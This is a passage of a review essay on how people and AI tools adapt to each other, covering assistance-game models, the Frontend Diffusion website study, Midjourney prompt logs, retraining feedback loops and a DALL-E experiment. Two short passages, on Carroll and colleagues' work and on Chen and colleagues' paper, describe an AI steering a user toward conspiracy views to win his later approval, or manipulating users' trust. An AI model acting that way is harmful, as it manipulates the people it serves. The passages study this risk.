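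Even a fixed goal may be hard to convey. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that the game leaves out important details of communication. In principle, an efficient solution could transmit θ to the machine, and both players would then know the goal. A user can't do that with a book cover, partly because of the gulf of envisioning.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person whose goal is fixed but who has to discover it. She repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns their value only by trying them. A robot sees her picks, but not how much she enjoys the results, and decides which option she actually gets. If it treats her most frequent pick as her settled preference, the pair can get stuck on a worse option because she never tries the better one. A robot that accounts for the fact that she is still learning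 shows her alternatives first. An image tool could offer varied pictures before treating a user's early choices as her taste.

Someone who chooses badly alone can still be easy to help. A person who keeps an option after every success and drops it after every disappointment switches too often to do well alone. But the right robot can infer from her switches exactly what she enjoyed, so together they can do as well as the best possible learner.

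In Chan and colleagues' game, the novelist would have preferred the empty pool all along and only later discovered that preference. But the picture may instead have created it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. It also cites evidence that how a question is worded affects the answer, so even asking "photograph or illustration?" might help form an intent.

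In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the goal change during the game and let the AI influence it, so there may be no single best policy. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would approve of them once they had converted him. A system that maximises his approval at each moment would convert him, because his later approval outweighs his first objections. A system that serves only his initial preferences avoids this, but can also hold people to views they would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

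### Preferences that emerge through interaction

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that preferences emerge through interaction and that developers should therefore train AI systems on whole interactions. They start from ordinary training on human feedback, which estimates a function r*(x, y) that scores output y for prompt x, so the same picture for the same prompt always gets the same score, whatever came before it.

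In the alternative, the reward at step t is r*(xₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬᴵ; τ₍<ₜ₎), where xₜ is the current context, aₜᴴ and aₜᴬᴵ are the person's and the AI's actions, and τ₍<ₜ₎ is the history of the interaction. Their actions also depend on hidden states such as goals, beliefs and expertise, which can change during the interaction. The developer trains the AI to maximise the sum of these rewards over the whole interaction. An empty pool could then receive a low reward on the novelist's first attempt and a high one on her third.

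Under this objective, an action that pleases the user now can still be bad. For example, a programmer may stop checking a coding assistant's work because its answer is fluent. An unwelcome question from the assistant may lead to better code. Chen and colleagues also define complementarity, which requires the reward when both partners act to exceed what either would have achieved alone.

The paper draws on studies of human teams and a two-day workshop with 70 researchers, and includes no experiment. Its notation allows preferences to emerge but does not show that they do. An assistance game could also include the history in its state, with a fixed θ that specifies how the novelist would judge each picture after any sequence of earlier ones. But she could hardly know all that in advance, so the assumption that she knows her goal would still fail.

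Chen and colleagues answer the objection that fixed tests are cheaper and easier to repeat by saying that their approach would supplement such tests. They also consider the objection that complementarity is a matter of workflow design, and reply that a model's behaviour itself changes what people check and delegate. They accept that an AI rewarded for long-term results might manipulate its users' trust or attention, and treat this as a reason for more research. Their formula leaves Carroll and colleagues' problem open because it does not specify whether the novelist's earlier or later judgement should determine the reward.

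### When both partners learn

Some models let both partners learn as they play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to improve their policies over repeated games. Over time, the pair can earn at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The result holds only if the person also follows the learning method, which real users may not do.

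Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, propose a form of mutual adaptation called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA). In their main experiment, an AI that sees only nearby squares has to cross an 8 × 8 grid, guided by a partner that sees the whole map and sends short symbols such as "N" or "3". The partner is a neural network standing in for a human. Training adjusts both networks and penalises each for moving too far from its initial behaviour.

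The pair reached the goal in 85.5 percent of attempts, compared with 70.3 percent when only the AI adapted. The comparison system also lacked several other components, including an instructor that guided the simulated human, so the difference can't be credited to mutual adaptation alone. In further tests, 15 variants of BiCA succeeded only 3 to 16 percent of the time, and Li and Song do not explain why the rates were so much lower.

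The penalty on the simulated human directly limits drift, but it works only because the researchers control that network's training. A developer cannot set such a limit on a real illustrator and would have to restrict how the tool influences her instead.

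## Frontend Diffusion: thirteen people building personal websites

In *Frontend Diffusion*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 13 students who used an AI tool to make personal websites. At least one student had little idea what such a site should contain, whereas the simulated people in many tests of the formal models know their goal from the start. The researchers call their findings bidirectional human-AI alignment, a term they take from the 2024 review by Shen's team.

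### How the tool turns a sketch into a website

The frontend is the part of a website that visitors see and click. In Frontend Diffusion, the user draws a layout from boxes, circles, lines and text, types a description of the site, and presses "Generate" to have the system build the frontend.

First, a language model turns the sketch and description into a product requirements document, a written plan of what the site should contain. The plan lists each picture the site needs as a search term with a size, such as "school(large)", and the system uses these terms to find photographs in a stock library. The model then writes the code from the plan and the user's original description.

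The system then refines the page automatically in four rounds. In each round, the model reads the current code, proposes three to five improvements, and rewrites the page with those ideas added to the user's description. The user can browse the versions and copy the code of any one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does all the writing and coding. It is an Anthropic model that was among the best at coding when the team ran the study.

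The refinement rounds take no new input from the user. According to Ding and colleagues' published instructions, the model bases its ideas on the existing code and a fixed list of concerns, including colour, typography and animation. It receives the user's description and the plan again only when it rewrites the page. A round can therefore make a page more polished without bringing it closer to what the user had in mind.

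In the original design, the user would state an intent and the system would handle everything else. *Frontend Diffusion* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier description of the system with no user study, presents it as a way to reduce "human intervention and communication costs".

### The sessions

The participants were four master's students and nine doctoral students, aged 23 to 31. Six already had a personal website, and three had no experience of web development. Each session lasted about 45 minutes. A researcher made one page as a demonstration, and the participant then spent 20 to 30 minutes making between one and five pages. The 13 participants made 47 pages in total. The study did not compare Frontend Diffusion with another tool, and nobody scored the pages independently.

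A 15- to 20-minute interview followed. The researcher asked whether the tool had understood the participant's intent, what features should be added, and whether the participant had felt a need for more interaction or guidance. The team then used thematic analysis, labelling passages in the transcripts and grouping the labels into themes. One theme was that AI enhances human abilities rather than replacing them, and the other was bidirectional alignment.

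### AI-initiated and human-initiated alignment

Ding and colleagues divide the second theme by who starts the exchange, whereas the other direction labels depend on who changes. A tutorial therefore counts as AI-initiated alignment even though the user learns from it, and a request to change one section counts as human-initiated even though the tool has to adjust.

Ding and colleagues treated the last row of the table as a separate topic in their February 2025 manuscript, then moved it under human-initiated alignment in the conference paper published that October.

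| Category | What participants wanted | What the tool did |
|---|---|---|
| AI-initiated: onboarding | Example websites, demo videos, tutorials on the parts of a page | Left this to the researcher's demonstration |
| AI-initiated: help with prompts | Follow-up questions, reminders about missing details | Generated the page without asking anything |
| Human-initiated: fine control | Prompts for one section, direct editing, previews of colours and images | Took one sketch and one description for the whole page |
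| Human-initiated: combining unexpected results | A way to merge the best parts of several versions | Offered the versions separately |
| Human-initiated: communicating dynamic behaviour | A way to show what moves or responds to a click | Guessed from the sketch and description |

One doctoral student didn't know "whether I should use certain key terminology, like cards or models". Cards are the boxed panels on many web pages, and by "models" he probably meant modals, windows that open on top of a page. This difficulty with wording is the instruction gap that Subramonyam and colleagues describe. The student thought people needed some experience with the tool to keep the number of attempts down. A master's student with a year of web development experience had a way around the problem. To get an animated solar system, she would ask for "one sphere rotating around another sphere". She may have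 known to do this before the session.

Design terms alone would not have helped a first-year doctoral student who had never had a website, did not know "what a grad student's website should entail", and so had no plan to describe. She and others suggested that the tool show example sites, which could help a beginner form an intent. But examples can also narrow that intent. Another participant complained that academics' websites already look alike because so many start from the same templates.

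A third-year doctoral student underlined the elements in a drawing that visitors could switch between two states, such as open and closed. The tool treated the underlines as part of the page's content. An underline can also mean a link or a heading, and a still drawing doesn't show what happens after a click, though a stronger model might have guessed correctly. Ding and colleagues suggest that users could add flowcharts or diagrams of a page's possible states.

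The tool's guessing worked better for a participant whose page included a music player. It kept the player in view as the page scrolled, which he had not requested but liked. He preferred writing to drawing because he had no design experience, while another participant found that sketches conveyed the layout better than text alone.

Participants also valued ideas they had not thought of. One was pleased that the tool added animations to her static sketch, and attributed this to the breadth of the AI's knowledge. The team's instructions contributed to this, since they told the model to emphasise responses to clicks and hovering, and to consider subtle animations during refinement. A participant who favoured minimalist design wanted to control details such as the rounding of corners, but the same instructions already required consistently rounded corners on buttons and boxes.

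The clearest account of user-side adjustment came from a fourth-year doctoral student who made four pages. She found it "interesting to learn how the system thinks" and to try to match her thinking to it. She liked that the tool picked up her intention without second-guessing her. But she also wanted something like Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered advice in older versions of Microsoft Office, to ask whether she had thought about colours or other details. Her comments show that she was adapting and enjoyed it, but they don't show whether her prompts improved or whether she dropped ideas the tool handled badly.

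### Requests for alignment, and alignment itself

Much of what Ding and colleagues call bidirectional alignment is a list of features participants wanted. The tool had no follow-up questions or previews, and users couldn't write prompts for just part of a page. The study is good evidence that some users want a more responsive tool, but it doesn't show the tool and its users adjusting to each other.

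The tool interpreted each sketch and description, sometimes very well. But the published instructions include nothing from a participant's earlier pages, so the model had no more information about that person's habits on the fifth page than on the first, and only the user could learn from one page to the next. If the student with the underlines had drawn them again, the model would have had no record of its first mistake.

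Ding and colleagues didn't measure that learning either. They had permission to record participants' screens, and four people made five pages each, so they might have been able to compare first and last prompts. But they publish only one example prompt per person and don't report whether prompts changed over time. The comparison would also have covered less than half an hour of use.

### What the interviews can establish

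Interviews can reveal things that a log of prompts cannot. Someone looking only at the sketch and the finished page could not tell that the underlines stood for toggles. One such case is enough to show that these misunderstandings occur and to suggest what might prevent them.

Thirteen interviews cannot establish how common the problem is or whether the features participants requested would help. The questions also shaped the answers, because people who are asked what a tool should add, or whether they needed more guidance, tend to think of something. Someone who tells an interviewer they would like the tool to ask follow-up questions may also find those questions tiresome after building several pages.

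Praise for the tool is weaker evidence than the specific difficulties. All 13 participants viewed AI as enhancing human abilities, but the researcher had asked them to choose between "enhances" and "replaces" soon after demonstrating the tool. In *Yours is better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore and found that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. The effect may be smaller among graduate students talking to other researchers, but the Frontend Diffusion study had no safeguard against it.

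Novelty can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically but had different colours or fonts, and were labelled "old" and "new". Up to 77 percent of people preferred the "new" one, and the label raised ratings of the search engine by as much as 7 percent. Both biases would make people judge Frontend Diffusion more favourably, so they don't explain why participants described particular failures.

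### Aligning on intermediate steps

Ding and colleagues expect AI systems to become better at breaking a broad request into steps by themselves. Because this can take a long time, they propose letting users examine and adjust the intermediate steps before the system produces the final result. One participant asked for a page about Indian vegetarian food, and the tool chose orange, yellow and green. He wanted to see several colour schemes and a set of images before it built the site.

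The October paper now describes the system as three agents and applies the proposal to them. A Design Agent writes the plan, a Code Agent builds the page, and a Critic Agent proposes improvements. Ding and colleagues suggest showing users what each agent does and letting them address it directly, for example to ask the Design Agent for more variations or the Critic Agent for another review. In Terry and colleagues' terms, this would be process alignment. Approving the plan would also be specification alignment, because the plan describes what the tool is about to make.

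The requirements document is an obvious place to start because the system already writes one. If the document had described the underlines as decoration, the student could have corrected it before the model wrote any code. The student who was unsure about "cards" might have learned the word from it. It would have been less useful to the student who didn't know what her website should contain, since she had nothing to check it against and might have accepted whatever it proposed. Reviewing the document also takes time, and the system was originally meant to save users that effort.

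Ding and colleagues did not test the proposal, but two later studies tested similar ideas. In *SketchDynamics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns rough storyboards into short animations and asks users about marks it can't interpret. For a curved arrow, it might show one preview in which the object rotates and another in which the arrow is just decoration. Eight people made 24 animations and received 87 of these questions. In 19 cases, they judged the result closer to their intent than the first version. Two of the 24 still failed, compared with five of 24 when a different group of eight had used the tool without the questions. Most participants welcomed the questions, though some felt that having to enter a speed or duration interrupted their sketching.

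In *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an editable plan for app and web screens. Their system sorts a user's description into fields, such as the target user, colours, and the function of each screen. After generating a screen, it fills in the choices the model made without being told and marks choices that conflict. When the user edits a field, the system instructs the model to change only the corresponding part of the screen.

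Fourteen designers, software engineers and product managers used this system and an ordinary chat interface, both built on the same generator. On a seven-point scale, they rated ease of making changes at an average of 6.0 with the editable fields and 3.7 with chat. They rated how well they could understand the output at 5.9 and 3.9. The difference was smaller for how well the result matched their goal, which they rated at 5.6 and 4.9. Five participants said that a small request in chat had changed unrelated parts of the design.

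Novelty alone probably doesn't explain the larger differences, which far exceed the rating shifts Ma and colleagues found. But Park and colleagues measured how much control people felt they had, without independently assessing whether the screens were closer to what people wanted. Some participants found that long descriptions lost nuance when the system divided them into fields, and several said that both systems struggled with distinctive styles. That could be a serious drawback for a personal website, whose owner may want it to look different from everyone else's.

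## Midjourney: how prompts change over repeated attempts

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) is an early large-scale study of how users adjust to an AI tool. It draws on prompts that users of the image generator Midjourney typed into open channels on Discord, a chat service, in early 2023. This public record is far larger than the Frontend Diffusion study's data, and it shows how prompts changed between attempts, whereas the Frontend Diffusion study did not track changes from one page to the next. Midjourney's weights stayed fixed during use, so only the user could adapt over a series of attempts.

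### From chat messages to threads

A user typed a prompt, and the Midjourney bot replied with four images. A user who liked one could request an "upscale", a higher-resolution copy. The researchers collected 693,528 prompts posted in one channel between 23 January and 1 March 2023. They removed prompts that contained images, were not in English, or had no text or no matching image. This left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users.

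Users upscaled 25 percent of these. The researchers took an upscale as a sign that the picture was good and matched the user's intent. They acknowledge that some people upscale a picture because it is comically bad, or to record their progress. A user might also upscale an attractive picture that isn't what they had in mind.

To follow changes over time, the researchers sorted the prompts into threads, each meant to contain one user's attempts at one picture. They put two consecutive prompts in the same thread if one contained the whole of the other, or if the number of distinct words the prompts shared, divided by the number of distinct words in both together, was above 0.3. For example, one user asked for a "cloaked man standing on a cliff looking at a nebula", then for a "destiny hunter" on a cliff looking at a "blue and black star". The full prompts share 6 of 15 distinct words, a ratio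 of 0.4, so they went in the same thread.

One researcher also sorted 500 prompts by hand, and two others each re-sorted 70 of them. Their agreement was 0.815, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule matched the hand sorting with an F1 score of 0.87, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. It misses some cases, such as "the flash run" and "the flash, ezra miller, speed force", which the researchers count as attempts at the same superhero picture but which share only two of their seven distinct words. The threads therefore probably underrepresent users who start again with new wording.

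The rule produced 107,051 threads with an average of 1.58 prompts each. Most users stopped after one or two.

### A tiger logo in four prompts

One thread begins with "walking tiger from side simple vector clean lines logo 2d royal luxurious 4k". The second prompt adds a white background. In the third, the tiger is running and the user adds "png", an image file format. In the fourth, it is jumping with its mouth open, and the user asks for gold and black. The prompt has grown from 13 words to 23.

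Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations for changes like these. One is that users see from the picture that they left something out, and add it. The person who wrote the tiger prompt may have wanted a white background all along. The other is that users learn to write in a style that gets better pictures from this model, even if the new words describe little of the picture's content. For example, the "4k" in the tiger prompt refers to a screen resolution.

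A third possibility is that the user thought of the jump only after seeing the tiger walk, as with the novelist's empty pool. *Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) calls such wishes latent preferences.

### What upscaled prompts have in common

The researchers looked for traits that distinguish prompts whose images users upscaled from other prompts, and matched most of these traits to one of their two explanations.

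| Average per prompt | Upscaled | Not upscaled | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.67 | 14.78 | Adding omitted details |
| Words per sentence | 14.19 | 12.63 | Adding omitted details |
| Depth of grammatical structure | 6.19 | 6.00 | Adding omitted details |
| Magic words as a share of all words | 0.109 | 0.096 | Adopting model-like language |
| Perplexity | 2173 | 2855 | Adopting model-like language |
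| Repeated words, relative to length | 0.040 | 0.035 | Adopting model-like language |
| Concreteness, from 1 to 5 | 3.2628 | 3.2629 | Neither (no reliable difference) |

"Magic words" are popular words that seem to add no real content, such as "beautiful", "8K" and "highly detailed". Online communities recommend them to make pictures more attractive. To count them, the researchers listed 175 words that appeared at least 1,000 times in the prompts and were more than 100 times as common there as in Google's Ngram database of books.

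Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers calculated it with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A perplexity of 2,000 means predicting each word or word fragment is, on average, as hard as guessing among 2,000 equally likely options. The upscaled prompts were therefore more predictable, though still very unlike ordinary prose.

Most of these differences are small, though with so many prompts even small differences are statistically reliable. Upscaled prompts were about two words longer on average. The researchers also trained one program to predict upscales from the pictures alone and another from the prompts alone. The first was right 55.6 percent of the time and the second 58.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The second result is more surprising because that program had no access to the pictures. But a prompt's wording also reveals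 its subject, and Midjourney may have drawn some subjects better than others.

### Ten attempts at one picture

To measure changes over time, the researchers used only the 645 threads with at least ten prompts (0.6 percent of the total), so that every average covered the same users. From the first attempt to the tenth, prompts became longer and grammatically more complex, repeated more words, and had lower perplexity. Most of these trends levelled off before the tenth attempt. The share of magic words dipped at first, then rose, and was still rising at the end.

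People who make ten attempts at one picture are unusual, and may be more demanding than most users or have chosen something Midjourney was bad at drawing. The researchers found similar trends when they included threads of two or more prompts, but in that analysis the later averages come from fewer and fewer people.

Prompts also converged in length. Threads whose prompts ended up longer had started with relatively short ones, and threads whose prompts ended up shorter had started with relatively long ones. The researchers suggest that users were moving toward a range of lengths that works well.

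Some of this pattern would arise by chance. If prompt lengths only fluctuated around an average, the threads that grew would still tend to have started short and those that shrank to have started long. But the threads that grew would then also have ended longer than those that shrank. Instead, the two groups ended at similar lengths, which is better evidence of convergence than their different starting points.

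### Missing details or the model's language

The traits in the table separate the two explanations less clearly than its last column suggests. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues note, and a longer prompt has more chances to repeat a word. A user who only added details could therefore have produced both signs of model-like language, lower perplexity and more repetition. The perplexity figures also come from GPT-2, so they don't directly measure which prompts Midjourney handled well.

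The list of magic words has a similar problem. The researchers chose the words by frequency, so the list includes "dinosaur", "watercolor", "tattoo", "logo" and "background". When the user making the tiger picture asked for a white background, the prompt's count of magic words rose, even though the request was a real instruction about the picture.

Multiplying average prompt length by the average share of magic words gives roughly 1.8 magic words in an upscaled prompt and 1.4 in the others. By that estimate, most of the two extra words in upscaled prompts were not magic words. The estimate doesn't show how much of the change was added detail, because some words on the magic-word list have real content and some words not on it may have been added only for their effect on the model.

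The researchers also had another AI model write captions for the pictures. Captions of upscaled pictures contained slightly fewer magic words and repetitions than captions of the other pictures, which suggests that the extra ones in the prompts did not reflect what the pictures showed. But the rise in magic words, the clearest sign of model-like language, did not reappear when the researchers repeated the ten-attempt analysis on prompts for Stable Diffusion, a different image generator. Every other trend did.

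The study can't show how much each explanation contributes because it has no record of what users wanted, and all of them used the same generator. Separating the two would require giving people the same target picture but different models, as *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) did with DALL-E. Even then, some changes would fit both explanations. When the novelist added "screen print", for example, she both supplied a missing detail and used the model's vocabulary.

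It is also unclear how much of the adjustment was unintentional. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users adapt "without necessarily noticing", but they did not ask any users. Users could also adapt deliberately, for example by adding "8K" because an online guide recommends it.

### Newer models and other measures

The prompts in the study predate version 5 of Midjourney, and some of the habits it recorded soon went out of date. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney v6 is now available for alpha testing*, Midjourney told version 6 users to say explicitly what they wanted and avoid "junk" like "award winning, photorealistic, 4k, 8k". Three of those four terms are on the list of magic words. Users who had learned to spell out details could still use that skill in the new version, but they had to drop any habit of adding terms like "8k".

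*ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) describes an online game, run in spring 2023, in which players tried to reproduce a target picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1. After each attempt, players saw a score for how similar their picture was to the target. Average scores rose from 51.9 to 70.3 out of 100 between the first and last prompts, but different players' prompts for the same picture remained almost as varied as at the start. Players mostly made small edits to their own first prompts. The continued variation between players is compatible with the Midjourney result because Vodrahalli and Zou compared the content of prompts, not traits such as length. Two players can both write 17 words and describe a picture quite differently.

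*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues, 2025) set a similar task with the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Twenty students each had ten attempts at ten pictures. Similarity to the target improved over roughly the first six attempts and then levelled off. When students ranked their own results, they put the tenth attempt first in 44 of 150 cases, against 15 expected by chance. They may have favoured it partly because they knew it was their last. Showing them a similarity score as they worked made no reliable difference.

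Repeated attempts may achieve less outside such games. *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhan, Ai and colleagues, 2024) examined about 30,000 sessions from the same collection of Stable Diffusion logs that the Midjourney researchers used for their check. The team generated pictures from each session's first and last prompts and scored them with programs trained to predict people's ratings. For most users, pictures from the last prompt scored barely higher than those from the first.

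One of those programs scores relevance as well as beauty. Zhan and colleagues treated the first prompt as the user's intent, so details added later might not have raised that score. But scores from a second program, which rates only visual appeal, also improved little. Users in these logs seem to have changed their wording in consistent ways without getting much more attractive pictures.

### Training on prompts that users have already adapted

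Developers could use upscales as human feedback without paying annotators. From each thread, they could take one image that the user upscaled and one that the user didn't, pair both with the upscaled image's prompt, and train a model to prefer the first. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn against doing this uncritically. If users have adapted their wording to the model, the next model will learn from prompts that already suit its predecessor. It may then respond even better to that style than to ordinary descriptions, which would give new users more reason to adopt the style and developers more such prompts to train on. The researchers left testing this loop to future work.

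Developers do use such data. *JourneyDB* (2023) is a public dataset of upscaled Midjourney pictures and their prompts, also collected from Discord. In *Hyper-Bagel*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used it to train a faster image generator. They reasoned that the data "closely aligns with practical usage" because users had written the original prompts. The Midjourney study gives reason to doubt this, since people who have adapted to Midjourney may write differently for it than for other tools.

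However, an AI model wrote the captions that Lu and colleagues describe. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) also describes training on pictures from JourneyDB and other sources, with machine-written captions that average about 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Replacing the prompts removes the wording that users adapted, but the users still determined which pictures are in the dataset.

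That choice can create its own feedback loop. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the pictures users pick from its output. They assume that the probability of a user picking a picture is proportional to eʳ, where r measures how much users like it.

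Suppose a tool makes glossy and flat pictures equally often and shows two at a time. When a user sees one of each, they pick the glossy one two-thirds of the time. If p is the current share of glossy pictures, the share among the picks is:

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 2/3

In this calculation, the share of pictures that aren't flat rises from 50 percent to 58 percent after one round of retraining, 86 percent after five and 98 percent after ten. Flat pictures almost disappear, even though users would still choose them a third of the time if offered both. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, with no other training data, the model always ends up making only the pictures with the highest r. Adding real data at every round limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

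*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users' tastes also move a little toward the model's average output after each round. With no outside data, whichever kind of picture has a large enough early advantage takes over, and users come to prefer it.

In an experiment with small pictures of ten kinds of object, simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. After 20 rounds, the share of aeroplanes had risen from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. Changing how quickly tastes shifted did not prevent this, so repeatedly selecting favourites was enough to cause it. When 90 percent of each round's training data came from an evenly balanced set of real photographs, the shares of all ten kinds stayed close to equal, whichever kind users initially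 preferred.

Developers may need less real data if they choose it carefully. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten kinds to keep a share of at least 8 percent each. An even mix of photographs failed to achieve this when it made up half the training data, but a mix weighted toward those four kinds succeeded when it made up a third.

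## DALL-E: an experiment that separates better models from better prompts

The Midjourney logs show that people changed their prompts, but not how much the new wording improved the pictures or whether it would have helped with another model. Eaman Jahani of the University of Maryland and seven colleagues measured both with two versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They ran the main experiment in December 2023, and the final version of the paper appeared in April 2026. By then two of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which helped fund the research, and a third was a visiting researcher at OpenAI.

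When a developer replaces a model with a better one, the same prompt may produce a picture closer to what the user wanted, which is AI-side adjustment. Users may also discover that the new model can follow longer instructions and start writing them, which is user-side adjustment. Comparing only the pictures from before and after the upgrade shows the combined effect of both adjustments.

### Copying a picture in ten attempts

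The team recruited 2,059 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and analysed the 1,893 who met its conditions. Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures, which included marketing images, graphic designs and photographs of buildings. They had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best picture ranked in the top 20 percent earned another $8.

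The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three tools, without telling them which:

- DALL-E 2, which received each prompt exactly as the participant typed it.
- DALL-E 3, a more capable successor, with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged.
- DALL-E 3 with its standard hidden rewriting, in which the language model GPT-4 rephrases the prompt and adds detail before the image model receives it.

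None of the tools had access to earlier prompts. Participants knew this from the instructions, but many still wrote second prompts that referred to the first, and average scores dipped on the second attempt. From the third attempt on, most wrote prompts that could stand alone. In a later experiment with the same interface, one person typed "on the last post make the book open", which a human partner would have understood, as the matchers in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram study understood "the ice skater".

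### Scoring the copies

The researchers scored each copy with CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers. Pictures with similar content or appearance get similar lists. If a is the list for the copy and b the list for the target, the score is their cosine similarity:

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the numbers' overall size. A score of 1 means the lists have the same pattern. Since the same prompt gives a different picture every time, the researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and averaged their scores.

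One target showed a masked woman with a shopping basket. Of the three copies the researchers published, the closest came from a prompt that listed her blond hair, surgical mask, black gloves, white T-shirt and red basket. The least similar came from a prompt that asked for a stock photo of a woman with groceries "during the pandemic" and mentioned black gloves. A person could imagine the scene from that prompt, but it leaves out most of the details that would affect the similarity score.

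Without the standard rewriting, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users (95 percent confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen DALL-E 3 picture would score higher than a randomly chosen DALL-E 2 picture about 55 percent of the time. Differences between one prompt and the next mattered much more than the upgrade.

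The weakest results gained the most. The fitted difference between the two models was about 0.022 at the bottom of the range and about 0.010 at the top.

### Running old prompts on the new model

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers used a method they call replay. They ran prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Those people had never seen a picture from DALL-E 3, so any improvement had to come from the model. The researchers then compared these pictures with the ones DALL-E 3 made from its own users' prompts. Both sets came from the same model, so any difference had to come from the prompts. They also ran DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

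The team ran the replays between March and June 2024. In case OpenAI had changed the models since December, they also reran every prompt on its original model and compared only the new pictures.

| Prompts written for | Run on | Average similarity, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | No reliable difference |

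The better model accounted for 0.0084, or 51 percent, of the total gain, and the changed prompts for 0.0079, or 48 percent. The two parts don't add up exactly to the total because the researchers estimated each figure separately.

The bottom row shows that DALL-E 2 did no better with prompts written for DALL-E 3 than with its own users' prompts, even though the DALL-E 3 prompts were about a quarter longer. If DALL-E 3 users had simply become better at describing pictures, their descriptions should have helped the older model too. Extra detail seems to help only when a model can act on it. Jahani and colleagues therefore call prompting a "dynamic complement", a skill that increases the value of a technology and has to change along with it.

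### How firm the even split is

"About half" is a rough estimate. The effect of the changed prompts has a p-value of 0.024, so if the prompts made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The corresponding 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.001 to 0.015, which means the changed prompts could account for less than a tenth of the total gain or as much as nine tenths. The estimate of the model's own effect is more precise because the researchers could compare identical prompts on both models.

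Other ways of scoring gave similar splits. With DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to match human judgement more closely, changed prompts accounted for 45 percent of the gain. The figure was 56 percent when the researchers adjusted the CLIP scores for the difficulty of each target and attempt. These checks use the same participants, so they don't reduce the uncertainty about how a different group would have behaved.

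The averages also include first attempts, when participants couldn't have adapted to their assigned tool because they hadn't yet seen a picture from it. In a line fitted to the scores, DALL-E 3's lead grows from about 0.013 on the first attempt to about 0.022 on the tenth. This growth is a more direct sign of learning than the average, although a better model might also have gained more from the same changes to prompts.

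The researchers compared people who learned DALL-E 2 from scratch with people who learned DALL-E 3 from scratch, and treated the difference as adaptation, although no participant switched from one model to the other. Someone who had used the older model for a year might adapt faster because they already know how to prompt, or more slowly because they have habits to unlearn. Jahani and colleagues mention this risk but couldn't test it. In their data, people who said they often used generative AI did slightly worse at copying than people who rarely used it, so general experience with such tools gave no obvious advantage. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

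### What participants changed

DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer on average, and the gap grew with each attempt. These users kept more of their previous prompt each time. Prompts also grew longer over repeated attempts in the Midjourney threads, but this experiment assigned models to users at random, which shows that the choice of model caused part of the change.

The researchers counted nouns and adjectives to check whether the additional words added content. These made up 48 percent of the words in DALL-E 3 prompts and 49 percent in DALL-E 2 prompts, so the longer prompts were not padded with grammatical words. The count can't rule out "magic words", however, because "beautiful" is an adjective just as "red" is. The replays also can't show which changes helped, because they compare whole prompts, and a participant who added a colour may also have rearranged the sentence.

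Chance also affected how participants revised their prompts. Each participant saw only one of the many pictures their prompt could have produced. The researchers reran the same prompt many times to tell whether that picture was unusually close to the target. After a lucky picture, participants wrote longer prompts and kept more of the old wording than after an unlucky one. They could not tell that the difference came from chance rather than their wording. A user could similarly become attached to a useless phrase because one good picture happened to follow it.

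### When a better model calls for less effort

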